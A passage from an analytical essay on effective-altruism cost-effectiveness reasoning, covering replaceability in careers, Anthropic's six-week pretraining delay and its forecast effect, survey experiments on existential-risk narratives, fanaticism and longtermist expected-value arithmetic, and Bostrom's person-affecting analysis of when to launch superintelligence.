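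So the hidden zero is much less of a worry when the backup funder is competent and wants to spend. But this check takes both organisations' estimates at face value and leaves out the risk of relying so heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, itself included, partly to reduce groupthink. A donor who shares that worry might choose something slightly below 4.5x over GiveWell.

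### Changing what other people give

Some effective altruists apply the same reasoning to people who advise donors. If an adviser persuades a committed effective altruist to move $1 million from a project that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105, the gain is 10 million units. Persuading an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from a worthless project to one that does 10 units per dollar gains just as much, even though the foundation's new project is far less effective than the one the effective altruist left. On this argument, a charity evaluator whose readers would have given well anyway is mostly moving money between good charities, and may do more good by attracting new donors than by refining its rankings.

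One objection is that the best options may differ so much from one another, especially across causes, that redirecting a committed donor is worth far more than the example suggests. Committed donors may also run short of good options, so that without advice they would give to something much worse or not give at all. The adviser's time has an opportunity cost too, since a talented person who spends a year improving a city foundation's arts budget could have spent that year on something more important.

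Ordinary foundations are also hard to persuade, because they often have reasons for giving that have little to do with cost-effectiveness. If an adviser succeeds half the time with the effective altruist and one time in twenty with the foundation, the expected gain is 5 million units from the effective altruist and half a million from the foundation. The arithmetic is still right, but an adviser can't use it without some idea of both success rates.

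### Jobs that someone else would take

In career choice, the problem is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do a job about as well if you did not take it. MacAskill's comparison of the doctor and the financier relied on this idea, as did the early advice of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retreated from its earlier position. It still accepted that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, but said that people had wrongly assumed it was close to zero. Some used this assumption to excuse harmful jobs, reasoning that someone else would do the harm anyway, and others used it to dismiss good jobs at charities. Even if your counterfactual impact is half your direct impact, it is still large when the direct harm or good is large.

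It gives three reasons why the fraction may be large. The employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary. The person it hires is usually the top candidate, who may be much better than the next one. The runner-up is then free to do good somewhere else. Suppose you would do 100 units of good in a job, the runner-up would do 80, and the runner-up adds 15 elsewhere if you take the job. Your impact is then 100 − 80 + 15 = 35 units, instead of the 20 you get by comparing only the good each of you would do in the job. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the job would have stayed empty, your expected impact rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 35 = 54.5, though an applicant rarely knows any of these numbers.

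Harmful jobs raise a further problem, because most non-consequentialist theories forbid harming someone even if that person would suffer the same harm anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a person just before a hitman would. A harmful job can also damage your character and reputation, or encourage others to take similar jobs.

80,000 Hours admitted it had sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful work, and apologised for being slow to correct the record. It now recommends asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, or relying on things that are easier to judge, such as personal fit and whether the organisation does high-impact work. It kept one part of the argument for high-earning careers, which is that a replacement in a well-paid job very probably wouldn't donate the money, because few people donate 30 per cent of their income.

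### Working for an AI company

An engineer who might speed up dangerous AI can say that someone else would do the work anyway. A safety researcher can use the same reasoning to conclude that joining an AI company is pointless. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of the argument for the whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

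In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can make overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, and describes one way this might work. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, such a recruit isn't fully replaceable, because someone who came for the salary wouldn't have sent rivals that message.

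Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a poor trade if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about.

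Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so this dispute is hard to settle. Individual applicants can at least look at the particular role, and they should also count what they would do outside their job description. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. If an employee signed and their replacement would not have, comparing only the research each would do misses that difference, though the employee may also have helped build the models that worry them.

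### Whether a delay at one company delays anything

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters suspect that their model slightly underestimates the delay.

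Research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figure comes from the same group's modelling, so this result doesn't independently support it.

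Any such estimate also needs an assumption about rivals. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on June 1 and a competitor would reach it on June 11. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and the competitor carried on, the capability would arrive ten days later than it otherwise would have. If the competitor also stopped for six weeks, the delay would be six weeks, and if it sped up because it saw a chance to take the lead, the delay would be less than ten days. The gaps between real companies are small enough for this to matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

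Slower American companies might also slow their followers. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If other American companies copied Anthropic's caution, as Amodei hopes, the effect would be larger. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, but supporting guardrails is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing a training run. The figure of 2 to 3 days covers the whole effect of the delay only if the model represents these responses correctly.

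It also measures only one benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day.

### Whether attention is a fixed budget

Critics of work on existential risk from AI often make a counterfactual claim of their own. They say people would pay more attention to the harms AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, if there were less talk of extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

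Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

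The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. If attention were a fixed budget, these ratings should have fallen. Across all groups in the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

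One result, from the second study, suggests distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a non-significant increase of 0.11 points. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

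Existential risks don't seem to have crowded present harms out of the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risks made up a small part of the coverage, which focused more on present harms. A survey of coverage can't show how much more attention those harms would have received without the talk of extinction, so the experiments are better evidence.

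But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. A reader can become more worried about both kinds of harm without giving anything up, whereas a foundation can't spend the same $1 million on both preventing AI takeover and fixing biased hiring software. Whether the work on hiring software loses money depends on what the foundation would otherwise have supported.

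## Speculative AI estimates that outweigh every alternative

A foundation choosing between AI takeover and biased hiring software could settle the matter with one multiplication if it counted everyone who might ever live. Under the expected-value premise, a large enough outcome can make up for almost any improbability. Srinivasan attacks the best-known sum of this kind, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to run human minds on computers. Suppose this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is then

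10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Srinivasan's essay gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people. That equals 10²⁰ lives, which is fewer than these inputs imply, but either figure makes curing cancer seem trivial by comparison.

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain modest good. Anyone who would give up a cure for cancer because of Bostrom's calculation is a fanatic in this sense. Srinivasan mainly worries that people can use such calculations to tell themselves what they want to hear. She suggests that anyone in Silicon Valley would like to think their work matters overwhelmingly to humanity, and she points to a 2015 EA conference at Google's headquarters, where existential risk dominated much of the discussion, and to the technology billionaires who fund work on it.

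A flattering conclusion can still be true, and people who profit from AI also have reasons to play down its dangers. Her worry applies more strongly to the inputs. Nobody can check either the 10⁵² or the 10⁻²⁰, and if one of them is a million times too high, the project is still estimated to save 10²⁴ lives, so almost nothing a researcher could find out would change the decision.

### The case without tiny probabilities

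Many people who worry about AI would say they don't need to rely on such small probabilities. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) quotes their defence of acting on such odds, which is that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of death is about 1 in 1 million.

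Some opponents of fanaticism would ignore any probability below a fixed threshold. Condorcet set the threshold at about 1 in 100,000, Borel at 1 in a million and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 in 10¹⁶. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is below all three, while Greaves and MacAskill's bound is roughly equal to Condorcet's threshold and well above the other two. But their bound describes what a society can do with $1 billion. If the chance is proportional to spending, a donor with $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting the catastrophe, and about a 1 in 5 chance of saving a life through a good health charity. She has to decide whether to judge her gift alone or together with all the other donors' gifts.

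Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone is worth 80,000 lives, so the $1 billion costs $12,500 a life. GiveWell (2017) estimates, on a page last updated in 2025, that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. More recently, GiveWell (2026) reported that it had directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expected the programmes to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 each. (This is a crude average, because the programmes have other benefits too.)

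On these figures, AI work costs only two and a half times as much per life. The costs would be equal if the chance were 1 in 40,000, and Greaves and MacAskill offer 1 in 100,000 only as a lower bound. A donor who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably choose either. AI work has an overwhelming advantage only if future people count too. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next million years, 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and the cost falls to $1 a life.

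### Three corrections to the large numbers

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, often because so many people may live in it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists' calculations overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that adding happy lives makes the world better, but corrects how the calculations treat risk over time, other risks and population.

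Thorstad starts with one of Bostrom's more cautious scenarios, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves 100 million lives in expectation. He objects that this is a reduction in *cumulative* risk, the chance that extinction happens at any time in the billion years. People today can mostly affect only *period* risk, the chance that it happens in this century or one soon after.

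A billion years is 10 million centuries, so if the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. r must be at most about 1.8 in a million (1.6 in the paper) for that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century.

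This correction matters less to someone who expects the risk to fall anyway. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years once it survives this century, lowering this century's risk by 1 in 10 million is enough to produce Bostrom's 10⁻⁸.

Thorstad's second correction is for background risk, the risk that humanity dies out from other causes. His example is a $250 billion biosecurity programme, modelled by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, that lowers the risk of a biological extinction event by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that Earth's population would otherwise stay at 10 billion for a million years, or 10,000 centuries. But if the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity will last only about five centuries on average, counting this one. The programme then protects a future 2,000 times shorter, so each year of life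 it saves costs 2,000 times as much. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, humanity will last about 100 centuries on average, and each year of life saved costs 100 times the original estimate.

| Biosecurity: cost per year of life gained | Original estimate | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of three models, with the programme lowering risk only in this century | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

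Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life. The biosecurity programme still costs less than that, at $50 or less, in the model with the highest biological risk if total risk is 1 per cent a century. In the other cases it costs more, often much more. So the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain by removing one danger, unless they also think the world will become much safer. Advanced AI might make it safer. Bostrom thinks superintelligence under human control could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, in which case getting AI right would lower the background risk too.

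The third correction concerns population. Longtermists often estimate how many people a region could support and assume that roughly that many will live there. But demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline, because women are having fewer children. They now have about 2.3 on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and far fewer than 2 in many countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

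If we count 30 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's bound implies a cost of about $2,600 a life. AI work would then be roughly twice as good as GiveWell's charities, compared with 5,000 times as good at $1 a life.

Settling other planets could make the population far larger, but Thorstad thinks it would happen more slowly than longtermists assume. Christian Tarsney modelled humanity spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that $1 million spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same sum spent on health if annual extinction risk is below 0.0135 per cent. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, which lowers that threshold almost tenfold. Chappell doubts that standard population models will hold once artificial wombs exist. Thorstad also leaves out digital minds,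 on which Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² depends. Someone who thinks such minds are likely and valuable has little reason to accept a total of 30 billion.

### How much credence astronomical stakes deserve

In late 2025 Chappell argued that corrections like these can't show that the stakes are low. Even if we should be 99 per cent confident in a model that implies low stakes, the *expected* stakes are high if the remaining 1 per cent goes to a model that implies astronomical stakes. He made an exception for cases where an equally credible possibility of astronomical harm cancels out the good.

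His main example was the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century. If it never falls, getting through this century is worth about five centuries of human life. If it stays at 20 per cent for only four more centuries and then almost vanishes for the rest of a billion years, getting through this one is worth about 4 million centuries. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the risk will never fall, but gives this second possibility the other 1 per cent, must still add 41,000 centuries to the expected value, so the possibility they consider very unlikely dominates the calculation.

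Thorstad replied in December 2025 that such credences need arguments. People can invent endless high-stakes stories, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Most must have minute probabilities, because they contradict one another and so their probabilities can't add up to more than one. He would give some of them less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad finds it far from obvious that this combination deserves a credence near 1 per cent.

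He also objects to using the move repeatedly. A longtermist may need a small credence in the time of perils, another in a vast population and a third in a moral theory that gives priority to future people. Each one reduces the final value by orders of magnitude, so enough of them could make even 10⁵² small.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, and had not set out to persuade anyone who thinks the right credence is negligible. He argued that Thorstad, who called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his published paper, had not given enough reason to rule it out. Chappell also finds Thorstad's dystopias much less credible than the time of perils. In another exchange, he says that he too gives negligible probability to some offers of astronomical reward, but finds preventing extinction more credible.

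Chappell is right that an "inconclusive" case for the time of perils doesn't make its probability low enough to ignore. In the example above, the hypothesis contributes more than the constant-risk view unless its probability is below about 1 in 800,000. But Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the probability they use. If each of his four claims has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still outweighs the constant-risk view. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, that probability falls to 1 in 100 million and the hypothesis hardly matters. Few people can say with confidence which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

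### Splitting the budget

Worldview diversification lets a funder act without settling the argument. The funder divides its budget among several moral outlooks, such as one that counts mainly people alive today and one that counts all future people, and tries to do the most good within each share. Chappell describes a similar scheme of philosophical "buckets", in which causes compete within a bucket and adding a bucket requires a deeper difference of principle.

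Suppose a funder has $100 million and gives half to health and half to AI. The health half saves about 10,000 lives. If only living people matter, the AI half saves 4,000 in expectation at $12,500 each, so the funder has saved 6,000 fewer than if it had given everything to health. If future people count and AI work really does save a life per dollar, the funder has forgone about 50 million lives by giving half to health. Someone who applied the expected-value premise across both outlooks would never accept that second loss, even with only a small credence in the longtermist outlook. Worldview diversification therefore limits the premise to choices within an outlook. It then needs some other way to set each outlook's share of the money. A funder can adjust those shares to suit its prior preferences, which brings back Srinivasan's worry in a milder form.

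In practice, AI hasn't received all the funding. Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion for the following two years in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

### Whose lives count when AI is delayed

The choice of outlook affects budgets, and it can also reverse the advice on whether to delay advanced AI, as two papers by Bostrom show.

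Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if none of them are digital. He still concluded that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. He added that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist but not the value of creating new ones.

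Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from that second view. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

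(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those years are also twice as good, the limit is 67 per cent.

Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 19 per cent. By the reasoning of the 2003 paper, the delay would be well worth it. But on the assumptions of the 2026 paper, about 22 per cent of people alive today would die during the delay, and average life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 890.

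Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In his basic timing model, people face a 2.5 per cent chance of death each year before launch, and safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once if safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk a year, because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting. If it removes 5 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still 32 per cent. If it removes half the risk each year, four years is enough.

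In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, so the best policy is often to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Placing less value on later years generally lengthens the recommended wait when life after launch is no better than life now, while giving priority to the old, sick and poor shortens it. An anti-ageing breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence could lengthen the wait considerably, and some critics think Bostrom should have made this a central alternative instead of a side case.

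Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can set the launch date at will, and a badly run pause could move development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. The person-affecting view also doesn't rule out every delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so at most about 0.006 per cent of people now alive would die during the 2 to 3 days of delay that forecasters expect from Anthropic's pause. Lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would make up for those deaths.

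The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that these restrictions are too convenient, because they let Bostrom publish an argument for rushing and then tell anyone who objects that he was only exploring one perspective. The complaint is unfair, since Bostrom states in the subtitle that his paper concerns "existing people". But a reader could easily take his comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery as general advice.

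Häggström's stronger objection is that the calculation ignores what existing people want. Bostrom considers only their concern for others alive now, and suggests that the wishes of grandparents and grandchildren roughly cancel out, but many people also care whether humanity continues. Häggström thinks that someone offered a chance to live to 1,000 would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

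Other critics point to a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The same inequality would then favour killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Killing people on purpose is different from taking a shared risk, and the outcome would be far more unequal. But some people would survive to have descendants, whereas Bostrom's original gamble has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. If that seems to count in favour of the mass killing, then humanity's survival matters apart from the years that existing people gain or lose.

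Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Getting that consent would address the complaint that Bostrom ignores people's preferences, but it would still leave out the future people whose interests determined the conclusion of his 2003 argument.
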